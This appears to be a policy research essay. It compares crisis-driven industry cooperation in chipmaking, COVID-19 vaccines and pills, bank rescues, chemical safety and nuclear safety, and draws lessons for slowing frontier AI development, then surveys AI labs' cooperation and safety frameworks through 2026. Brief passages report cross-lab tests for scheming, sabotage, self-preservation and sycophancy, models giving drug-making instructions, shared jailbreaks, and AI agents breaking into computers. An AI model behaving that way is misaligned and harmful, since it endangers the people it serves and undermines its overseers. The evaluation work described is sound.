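Ham and colleagues conclude that "collective crisis" in the chip industry tends to produce "collective action". The budgets of four consortia roughly fit this pattern. Two of them, the International 300mm Initiative (I300I) and Selete, helped the industry switch to larger silicon wafers in the late 1990s.

| Consortium | Position of the companies that founded it | Yearly budget | Public share |
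|---|---|---|---|
| VLSI project, 1976–79 | Japanese companies feared IBM | $70 million | 40% |
| SEMATECH, 1988–94 | American companies were losing to Japan | $200 million | 50% |
| I300I, from 1996 | American companies had recovered | $24 million | None |
| Selete, from 1996 | Japanese companies were losing ground to South Korea and Taiwan | $56 million | None |

The last two make the most informative comparison because they started within months of each other and worked on the same problem. Early plans for I300I called for up to $100 million a year, but its prospective members chose a much cheaper program. The Japanese companies, which were in more trouble, spent more than twice as much. Companies seem to put more into cooperation when they feel threatened and less once they feel safe, though four examples cannot prove this, and I300I also saved money by leaving more of the costs to equipment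 suppliers.

As the Japanese threat receded, SEMATECH stopped being purely American. Its subsidiary I300I included European, South Korean and Taiwanese companies, and in 1999 SEMATECH reorganised as an international body. Japanese competition had helped to start the cooperation, but the companies found other reasons to continue. Switching to larger wafers would cost more than $10 billion in new tools alone, and Intel and IBM had both lost money by leading earlier switches by themselves.

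A foreign rival also influenced what the companies cooperated on. They wanted to catch up, so they worked together to go faster. In 1992 SEMATECH set out to introduce a new generation of manufacturing technology every two years instead of every three. It led work on an industry "roadmap", in which chipmakers and suppliers agreed which technologies they would need and when. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, credits this coordination with helping to speed up the industry, although he notes that competition was intensifying anyway. Flamm had helped to shape the government's policy on SEMATECH, so his assessment is not independent.

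The faster schedule was expensive, and there were repeated calls to slow it down so that companies could earn more from each generation. Flamm reports that these calls failed. No company wanted to delay its new technology while there was a decent chance that rivals would keep to the two-year schedule and reach the market first.

The chipmakers had much of what a pacing agreement among AI developers would need, including regular meetings, a shared timetable and long experience of working together. They still did not slow down, but all they stood to gain from doing so was higher profits, and an agreement to delay products for that purpose would have invited an antitrust case. AI developers would have a better reason to slow down if they believed moving too fast could end in catastrophe.

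## Where did collaboration in an emergency fail?

Comparing SEMATECH with U.S. Memories explains more than studying either alone. Three other pairs allow the same kind of comparison: vaccines and pills for COVID-19, two rescues on Wall Street, and safety programmes for chemical and nuclear plants. In each pair, four differences might explain why one effort did better:

- how much a company lost by holding out;
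- whether anyone could punish it for holding out;
- how many parties had to agree;
- whether they had to share their main advantage over competitors.

### The COVID-19 Technology Access Pool

WHO and Costa Rica launched the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool on 29 May 2020. WHO's *Solidarity Call to Action* asked companies, universities and governments to pool the knowledge, intellectual property and data needed to fight the disease. Patent holders were to license their rights to any qualified manufacturer in the world. *COVID-19 Technology Access Pool is Launched* lists further requests, including prompt publication of gene sequences and trial results, and help for manufacturers setting up local production.

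Joining the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool was voluntary. Devex's *WHO and Costa Rica launch COVID-19 Technology Access Pool* reported that 37 countries supported it but many key players were missing. The United States, Germany and the United Kingdom, home to most of the leading vaccine makers, did not sign up.

The companies had rejected the idea a day earlier, at a briefing held by their international federation. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, called the pool "nonsense" and "outdated". He argued that companies were investing billions of dollars to find treatments and vaccines, and that taking their intellectual property would be "dangerous", according to FDAnews' *Pharma CEOs slam WHO's patent sharing pool for COVID-19 products*. AstraZeneca's chief executive said he had not heard of the proposal. Knowledge Ecology International's *AstraZeneca, Pfizer, IFPMA on the WHO COVID-19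 Pool* (2020) reports that the federation's head, Thomas Cueni, thought people were wrong to focus on vaccine patents, because know-how was the larger issue.

A year later no drug maker had contributed. Fortune's *The vaccine patent debate heats up* (2021) called it inevitable that the companies could now face compulsory sharing, because the US government had just backed a waiver of vaccine patents. Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, told analysts that he "didn't lose a minute of sleep" over the news. According to BioSpace's *Pharma Industry Leaders*, he said anyone who wanted to make an mRNA vaccine would have to buy the machines and invent the manufacturing process, and that people who knew how were not available to hire. In June 2022 members of the World Trade Organization agreed to a much narrower waiver than its supporters had wanted.

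Public laboratories made the first contributions. Spain's national research council licensed an antibody test in November 2021, and the US National Institutes of Health offered 11 technologies in May 2022. The first company to share a finished vaccine was Medigen, a small Taiwanese manufacturer, in August 2023, more than three months after the global emergency ended.

### The mRNA hub and COVAX

WHO tried a more direct approach in June 2021, when it chose a group in South Africa to learn how to make mRNA vaccines and teach manufacturers in other countries. It asked Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech for help, and they declined. Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, used the published genetic sequence of Moderna's vaccine to make its own version in the laboratory by February 2022. WHO eventually chose 15 manufacturers in low- and middle-income countries to receive the technology, but the vaccine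 did not reach the public during the emergency.

Afrigen was delayed because it had to work out for itself how to make the vaccine reliably and in quantity. Patents did not hold it up, given Moderna's patent promise. Cueni and Bancel were right that know-how mattered more than patents. That is also why the companies had the most to lose by sharing it.

COVAX, a scheme run by WHO and two other organisations to buy vaccines for the whole world, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. That September it cut its forecast to about 1.4 billion. It delivered its billionth dose in mid-January 2022, so it had met less than half of its original target by the deadline.

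Governments deserve more of the blame for COVAX's shortage of vaccines than companies do. Rich countries ordered most of the early supply before COVAX had raised enough money to compete. COVAX then relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and India restricted exports in the spring of 2021 as its own epidemic worsened. But manufacturers also decided whom to serve first. Moderna didn't agree to supply COVAX until May 2021, and it scheduled most of the doses for 2022.

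### Licences for antiviral pills

Drug makers were much more willing to share their antiviral pills. They shared them through the Medicines Patent Pool, a UN-backed organisation that negotiates licences with patent holders and passes them on to makers of generic drugs.

| Antiviral | Patent holder | Generic makers licensed | Countries they could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molnupiravir | Merck | 27 | 105 |
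| Paxlovid | Pfizer | 36 | 95 |
| Ensitrelvir | Shionogi | 7 | 117 |

The figures for molnupiravir and Paxlovid come from the Medicines Patent Pool (2022), and those for ensitrelvir from Health Policy Watch's *Medicines Patent Pool Announces Licenses for Generic COVID-19 Antiviral*. Merck signed its agreement in October 2021 and Pfizer signed in November. Both agreed to take no royalties while the WHO emergency lasted (GaBI Online, *MPP agreements allow generics production of Merck and Pfizer’s COVID-19 treatments*, 2021). After that, only Pfizer's low-income markets would stay royalty-free (Ravelo, *35 companies in 12 nations to manufacture Pfizer's oral COVID-19 drug*, 2022).

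These licences were slow to help patients. The Center for Global Development noted months later that the patent holders' versions were still the only ones on the market. WHO approved the first generic version of Paxlovid in December 2022, more than a year after Pfizer signed.

Pfizer refused to join the technology pool but licensed its pill, Paxlovid, 18 months later. The licence covered poorer countries, where Pfizer expected to earn little, and left it free to sell the pill everywhere else. Paxlovid sales reached nearly $19 billion in 2022. A generic company that learns to make one pill also gains little that would help it invent the next one, whereas a manufacturer that mastered mRNA could go on to compete in vaccines for other diseases.

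Political pressure might explain the difference between the two schemes, since by late 2021 the companies had faced a year of criticism over vaccine supply and the waiver talks were continuing. Sanctions and the number of parties do not explain it, because nobody could punish a company for staying out of either scheme and any company could join without waiting for the others.

The two schemes were partly linked. From the start, WHO had asked companies to license their technology to the Medicines Patent Pool, and the Medicines Patent Pool (2020) welcomed WHO's technology pool on the day it launched. But the Medicines Patent Pool had ten years' experience of negotiating licences for HIV and other drugs, while WHO had to build most of its scheme during the pandemic.

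### The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund that had borrowed heavily to make large bets on bond prices. After Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, the fund's net assets fell from $2.3 billion to about $500 million in three weeks, according to the Tampa Bay Times' *Fed engineers bailout to save hedge fund from itself* (1998).

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that the fund's creditors would all sell their collateral at once and that some markets might stop working for a day or more. It invited the main creditors to its offices, and 14 of the 16 firms that attended agreed to put in a total of $3.6 billion. Eleven paid $300 million each, while Société Générale, Paribas and Lehman Brothers paid less. Crédit Agricole and Bear Stearns, which processed the fund's trades, refused.

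The Federal Reserve hosted the talks and applied some pressure, but contributed no money. Fleming and Liu point out in *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management* that the creditors had the most to lose from a bankruptcy. A government working group later estimated that the fund's 17 largest counterparties could have lost $3–5 billion in total, with some firms losing $300–500 million each. A firm that paid $300 million therefore spent roughly what it might otherwise have lost. In return, the 14 firms received 90% of the fund and control over how to wind it down. They got their money back by early 2000.

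Two of the 16 firms, Bear Stearns and Crédit Agricole, benefited from the rescue without paying for it. The other 14 could have refused to pay unless everyone did, but they tolerated two free riders because each still had more to gain from saving the fund than from insisting on fairness.

### The weekend Lehman Brothers failed

Ten years later the New York Fed tried the same method on Lehman Brothers, a far larger investment bank with more than $600 billion in assets. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), the official investigation for the bankruptcy court, found that the other banks agreed to help, although many accounts of that weekend suggest that they refused.

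The heads of 12 financial firms, including JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley, Citigroup and UBS, came to the New York Fed on the evening of Friday 12 September 2008. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson gave them until the end of the weekend to work out how somebody could buy Lehman. Bank of America and Barclays, the two possible buyers, stayed away from the meeting. Paulson told the others that "not one penny" would come from the government.

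This was partly a bargaining position. In March the Fed had lent $29 billion to help JPMorgan buy Bear Stearns, and officials wanted the banks to think of LTCM as the model for Lehman instead. Valukas quotes a draft plan from two days before the meeting, in which New York Fed staff proposed deciding how much they would lend to the banks' rescue without telling the banks they were willing to lend. Christopher Cox, who headed the Securities and Exchange Commission, said most of the executives probably took Paulson's statement for a negotiating tactic and were surprised to find there really was no money.

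Many of the banks had lent to Lehman or traded with it, which gave them reason to help. But they were supposed to finance Lehman's bad property investments so that another bank could buy the rest, whereas the contributors at LTCM had bought the fund for themselves. The New York Fed's chief lawyer recalled the banks' concern that they would be paying for "a sweetheart deal for one of their competitors".

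They nevertheless agreed to provide at least $20 billion to help Barclays buy Lehman. Split equally among 12 firms, that was about $1.7 billion each, more than five times what most of the creditors had paid in 1998. One participant told CNNMoney (2008) that by Sunday morning there was "a doable deal on the table". Bank of America had meanwhile turned to Merrill Lynch, which it agreed to buy that Sunday.

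Barclays' deal to buy Lehman failed because nobody would guarantee Lehman's trades. The New York Fed wanted Barclays to guarantee them until the purchase was complete, as JPMorgan had done for Bear Stearns. Under British rules, Barclays first needed its shareholders' approval, which it could not get over a weekend. By Sunday evening in London, Barclays and its regulator, the Financial Services Authority, had agreed that neither could approve a purchase on those terms. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday.

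According to the Taipei Times (2009), British officials would allow Barclays to bid for Lehman only with a large financial guarantee from the US Treasury or the private sector, and the Bank of England thought British banks were already short of capital. A second CNNMoney (2008) article reports a suspicion that Barclays had never been very serious about getting approval, because it might be able to buy the parts it wanted more cheaply later. Barclays did buy Lehman's main American business within days of the bankruptcy, though that does not prove it had planned to.

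The 12 banks offered to cover a large but fixed cost, and each could work out its share. The guarantee had no obvious limit, and one company would have had to carry it alone while customers were fleeing Lehman. The banks could have offered to share that risk too, but they cooperated only on the fixed cost.

Losing two creditors in 1998 only made the rescue slightly more expensive for the rest. But the whole 2008 plan depended on a single buyer and on a foreign regulator whose duty was to protect British banks. An AI agreement that needed one particular company or government would have the same weakness, however many others signed.

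Expectations of public money may also have weakened the attempt to rescue Lehman, but it is hard to know how much because the two cases differ in too many other ways. LTCM failed when the large banks were mostly healthy, while Lehman failed when several of them feared for their own survival. Lehman also competed directly with the firms that were supposed to save it.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of every chemical company, and Canadian firms responded with a safety programme called Responsible Care. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade group, adopted it in 1989 and required all its members to take part. The members, about 180 companies in the late 1990s, made most of the chemicals produced in the United States.

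King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe how little the programme could enforce. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Under the pollution code, a company had to reduce its waste continually but chose its own target, and could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress. One of the association's directors called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that ignored the codes, but had never done so.

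King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of product, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. This let them compare a large pesticide factory with a small paint factory.

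The companies that joined were mostly large, well known and focused on chemicals, so they had the most to gain from a better reputation for the industry. They also polluted more than others of their size and type. In the simpler statistical models, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each company or plant with its own past, but they could estimate the effect of membership this way only from companies that joined or left after 1990. None of the results showed that membership helped.

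Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, companies outside the programme improved faster than before, while members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. They also caution that members may have looked dirtier at first only because they reported their emissions more carefully.

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major crisis in the industry, and less after the Responsible Care programme began. The programme may therefore have protected its members' reputations without making the companies cleaner. If so, it removed part of the pressure that had led them to cooperate.

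Later research on the same programme is more favourable on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different method put the figure at 0.66. But *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), by the same two economists, found that members' plants emitted about 16% more toxic pollution than comparable plants outside the programme.

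One plausible explanation is that accidents harm the company itself, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. An explosion destroys equipment, injures staff and stops production, so managers have a reason to take advice on preventing it. Companies may have used the programme's help when it saved them money and otherwise ignored the codes.

In 2005 the association began requiring members to obtain outside certification, but Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that emissions from members' plants fell no faster afterwards. This suggests that inspection alone was not enough to fix the programme. The certifiers checked whether a company had suitable management systems, and the programme still set no limit on emissions.

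### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Nine months later, the American companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's standard history, takes its title from the head of Detroit Edison, who told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against nuclear power and close all their plants.

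INPO's inspections are far more demanding than Responsible Care's self-assessments. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered a similar body for oil companies in 2011, reported that INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each site every two years. Some of the inspectors work permanently for INPO, and others are on loan from competing operators. Each inspection takes five or six weeks, including two at the plant.

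INPO then grades every site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president privately shows all the chief executives the grades, and the head of a company with a 4 has to explain it on the spot. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes an executive from Rees's book who called this "management by embarrassment". Privacy made the criticism harsher. When INPO used to circulate its reports throughout the industry, its inspectors softened their language because chief executives were nervous about who might read them.

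Poor grades brought a financial penalty as well as embarrassment. The operators insure their plants through a company they own jointly, which charges less for sites with good grades. The insurer also requires them to belong to INPO or arrange equally strict oversight, and no operator had ever left INPO.

INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In the mid-1980s, INPO's inspectors repeatedly found serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. The company did little until the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then convened a panel of industry executives, who condemned the company's recovery plan. Several of the company's top managers lost their jobs in 1988.

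Some people put more emphasis on accident liability law. Devanney, in an opinion article, argues that the Price-Anderson Act made the operators insure one another, because they must all contribute if an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers. But in 1979 an operator could owe at most $5 million per reactor, much less than it would lose if its own plant had to close, so the fear of closure was probably stronger.

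By most measures, American nuclear plants became safer and more reliable. Taylor and Wolak report that the plants produced less than half of their maximum output in the early 1970s and about 91% in 2010, with fewer unplanned shutdowns. They credit INPO with part of this improvement, along with mergers, stricter federal oversight and changes in electricity pricing. These causes are difficult to separate. Every American operator joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemicals. The statistical evidence for INPO's success is therefore weaker than the evidence for Responsible Care's disappointing results.

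Neither INPO nor the NRC prevented a near miss at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant. In 2002, workers there found that corrosion had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. According to an official report cited in SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, senior NRC staff had delayed an emergency shutdown partly to avoid hurting the owner's finances.

The nuclear operators also found it easier to cooperate than chemical companies would have. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, INPO's former head, Ellis (2015), lists the reasons INPO is hard to copy. Power companies mostly served separate regions, so they competed little. They used nearly identical technology and had few secrets to protect. Frontier AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely.

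Taylor and Wolak add that regulators set the price of electricity, so an operator gained little by taking risks to produce more. They warned that this was changing. A plant that could make electricity for about $15 per megawatt-hour might now sell it for as much as $3,000 on a hot day in Texas, which gave its owner a strong reason to postpone a safety shutdown. INPO had done its best work when operators had little to gain from taking such risks.

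### Which differences mattered most?

| Effort | Loss from holding out | Penalty for holding out | Who had to agree | Did it involve a main advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology pool | Small | None | Each company separately | Yes, for mRNA vaccine makers |
| Antiviral licences | Small | None | Each company separately | Mostly not |
| Lehman | Possibly large | Official disapproval | The banks, Barclays and the UK regulator | No, but it would have helped a competitor |
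| LTCM | Large for some creditors | Official disapproval | Enough creditors to raise the money | No |
| Responsible Care | Damage to reputation | Expulsion, in theory | About 180 companies | No |
| INPO | Possible closure of every plant | Higher premiums, or a shutdown order | Every nuclear operator | No |

The number of parties explains less about these outcomes than one might expect. The technology pool needed only one leading vaccine maker to start, but could not get one. INPO signed up every operator, though there were still 45 of them in 1995. A small group of AI developers can negotiate more easily, but these cases give little reason to think that being few is enough to make them cooperate.

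Sanctions seem to matter most when outsiders cannot easily see who is cooperating. LTCM's creditors needed no inspectors, because each firm either paid its $300 million or did not. A chemical company, by contrast, could sign a code and change very little. Like pollution control, safety work at an AI developer is hard to check, because a company can announce a policy and quietly give it few staff or little computing power.

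Of the companies in the table, only the vaccine makers would have had to give up a main advantage to take part, and they refused even during a pandemic that killed millions. The same industry had lent its drugs to ACTIV's trials and later licensed its pills. An agreement to limit the pace of AI development would require the leading company to give up its lead, which is closer to asking Moderna to share its manufacturing process than to asking Merck to license a pill.

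The nuclear operators had an unusually strong reason to care about their competitors' mistakes. Taylor and Wolak contrast them with banks, which did much less to restrain one another before 2008. Electricity can come from other sources, so a country can abandon nuclear power after an accident, as several decided to do after the Fukushima disaster in 2011. Governments regard banking as essential and do not shut it down when one bank fails. AI developers would have the same reason as the nuclear operators to care about one another's mistakes only if they believed that a disaster at one company could lead governments to shut down the rest. That becomes harder to believe as more of the economy depends on their products.

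## What had AI developers done together before mid-2026?

By May 2026, rival AI developers had shared security information, tested some of each other's released models and signed two sets of broad safety promises. There is no public evidence that they had ever agreed to delay a model. Some had promised to hold back on their own in certain circumstances, and Anthropic had since dropped the strictest of those promises.

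### Sharing information

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded a nonprofit called the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and the Forum's director listed the same six members in testimony to Congress in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026). They did not include Elon Musk's AI company or any Chinese developer.

The founders wanted the Forum to set up secure ways of sharing information about AI risks. It took them 20 months, partly because the companies' lawyers had to settle what they could safely exchange. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, from March 2025, lists what the agreement covers:

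- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to break into a model or tamper with it;
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

Sharing is voluntary, so a member can keep an embarrassing discovery to itself. About a year later, the Forum reported in its *Progress Update* that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and that it had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for questions that could have a harmless or dangerous purpose. But it did not say how many warnings members had exchanged or whether any had changed a company's plans, so outsiders cannot tell how much the agreement achieved.

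In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The companies had a safety reason to stop this, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But they would have wanted to stop it even if AI were harmless, because the copying helps Chinese competitors catch up. American chipmakers cooperated against Japan for much the same reason. Bloomberg's report is therefore weak evidence that danger makes rivals cooperate.

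The members of the Frontier Model Forum pooled little money. In October 2023 the Forum announced a safety research fund of just over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists. SEMATECH, a consortium of US chipmakers, spent about 20 times as much every year.

### Testing each other's models

The tests that Sutskever cited as a first step took place in the summer of 2025. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Both companies relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

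OpenAI compared Claude models with its own in four areas. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly better than o3, OpenAI's best performer. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions designed to catch models making things up, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more questions but made up more answers. In tests for scheming, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 schemed least often.

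Anthropic used simulated scenarios to look for sabotage, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, and o3 behaved best. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with harmful requests, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

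Both companies let a competitor publish unflattering results about their products, which companies rarely do. OpenAI cautioned against reading the results as an exact comparison, because each company knew its own models better and the tests were deliberately difficult.

The companies tested only released models, which was much less risky for them than testing unreleased ones but came too late to delay a release. OpenAI ran all its tests of Claude through a service that any customer could use, so Anthropic revealed little about how it built the models. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 before the results came out, so it could answer some of the criticism by pointing to improvements in the new model. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of regulators may have kept unreleased models out of the exercise.

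The companies also kept this cooperation separate from their other dealings. In August 2025, the month they published the results, Anthropic accused OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms of service and cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, but Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing.

### Promises made to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have their models tested before release, share information about risks, report publicly on what their models could do, and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of the model. Nine more companies signed over the following year.

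In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was slightly above half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company may have good security without describing it publicly, so these scores could understate what some companies did. But they show that outsiders often could not check whether a company had kept its commitments.

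The commitments that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were stricter on paper. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, defining the level of risk it considered intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or release the model. The companies made no exception for when a rival was less careful. But each chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise a company that ignored them.

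Most of the leading developers published their frameworks by the deadline. Musk's xAI had only a draft by then and finished it in August 2025, and several smaller signatories published nothing in time. Google had a framework, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the model's safety results and began to publish them only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and the company denied it.

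The companies copied one another's standards. A footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges that two of its new internal reports parallel ones Anthropic had already introduced, and another says Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes an "emerging industry consensus" on when a model's biological abilities may call for more testing or stronger safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the companies' frameworks then served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The copying is good evidence that companies matched one another's practices, at least where they could do so without slowing down much.

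### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI had made a much bigger promise in its charter, first published in April 2018 (Willison 2026 traces the document's history). If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI cited this clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one of the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

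Keeping this promise would remove one of the most dangerous features of a race, a close contest near the finish in which both sides cut corners. But by May 2026 OpenAI had not announced that it was invoking the clause. It would be hard to prove that it should have, because the clause is so vague that OpenAI could always decide a rival was not careful enough or not close enough to success.

The promise also applies only when OpenAI is behind. Merck was also behind when it helped Johnson & Johnson, but it had many other products to sell, whereas OpenAI would be giving up the main purpose of its business.

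In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that did not repeat the promise (Euronews, *OpenAI just changed its principals*, 2026). In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This would cover more situations than the charter, since OpenAI could be ahead and still have to wait. However, Altman stated an expectation and did not commit OpenAI to stopping. The charter was still on the company's website in June, so OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the older promise.

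### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Musk, who announced his own AI company that July.

No lab paused in response to the letter. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that none could be confident the others would follow. That is probably part of the explanation, but some developers would have kept going even if the others had been guaranteed to pause. Many researchers did not think the next models would be dangerous, and Amodei still believes a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little. The letter's failure therefore shows that a public appeal could not stop the race while the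 danger was mostly hypothetical. The convergence prediction applies when the danger is visible, so this case hardly counts against it.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Safety frameworks contain promises that could slow a company down. OpenAI, for example, says in its framework that it would halt further development if a model reached a "Critical" level of self-improvement, and would not resume until it had worked out adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level if it can speed up AI research enough that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and can sustain that pace for several months.

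The same framework contains an exception. OpenAI's April announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework's full text also covers rivals that develop such a system without releasing it, and the exception applies at the Critical level, so OpenAI could conceivably relax its promise to halt.

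Before relaxing its own safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Two companies that both followed this last rule could not keep undercutting each other, but a third company with very weak safeguards could allow both to relax theirs. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism, and cited Max Tegmark, president of the institute behind the pause letter.

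Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is vaguer. It presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one company used them. It also warns that Google's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures, but it doesn't specify how many others would have to do so or how similar the measures would have to be.

Anthropic changed its position the most. Under earlier versions of its policy, it would pause, whatever its rivals did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this with a list of measures the company planned to take regardless of what others did and a more ambitious list for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them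 unilaterally".

Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in three situations, which mostly involve "highly capable" models. For now, that means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

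| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no rival will soon | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case | To match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
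| A rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The appendix does not mention the last situation, but the others imply it. Even then, if Anthropic justified going ahead mainly by pointing to its rivals, it would have to explain the comparison in a published report and get approval from its board and from the trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic's policy still included the competitor appendix in July 2026.

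### Are these clauses racing or conditional cooperation?

The timing supports the suspicion that the companies were simply racing. They made their firmest promises when dangerous models seemed distant, and loosened them as those models came closer. Anthropic changed its policy even though, by its own account, the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now thought safety commitments from any lab were worthless.

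Game theory suggests a kinder interpretation. If the race is an assurance game, a sensible developer would promise to slow down only if the others did. Such a promise may even do more good than an unconditional one, because a competitor gains something by being careful if Anthropic will stop only when the competitor is careful too. If Anthropic will stop whatever happens, the competitor can carry on and take its customers.

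Anthropic's appendix fits this interpretation better than OpenAI's clause because Anthropic promises to do more when its rivals do more, while OpenAI's clause only lets OpenAI do less when a rival does less. But a conditional promise influences rivals only if they know how to satisfy it and can show that they have. Anthropic requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single secretive company could release it from its promise to match the others. Anthropic would also judge the evidence itself, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

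Another problem is that developers are only months apart, so Anthropic would rarely have a significant lead, and any delay it made while ahead could be short. It is more likely to be level with at least one competitor whose safeguards it considers weak, and it has not promised to wait in that situation.

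## How did AI developers respond to the alarms of 2026?

Between June and December 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for a slowdown, and the heads of the leading companies said they wanted one too. No government ordered the companies to slow down, so their response was largely voluntary. These months are the most direct test so far of the convergence prediction.

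### The summer's alarms

In June the Anthropic Institute, a research group within the company, published an essay offering a conditional slowdown. This fit Anthropic's policy since February, under which most of its promises to wait depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic gives up nothing until somebody meets the conditions, but by making the offer it lets competitors know that it might see the race as an assurance game.

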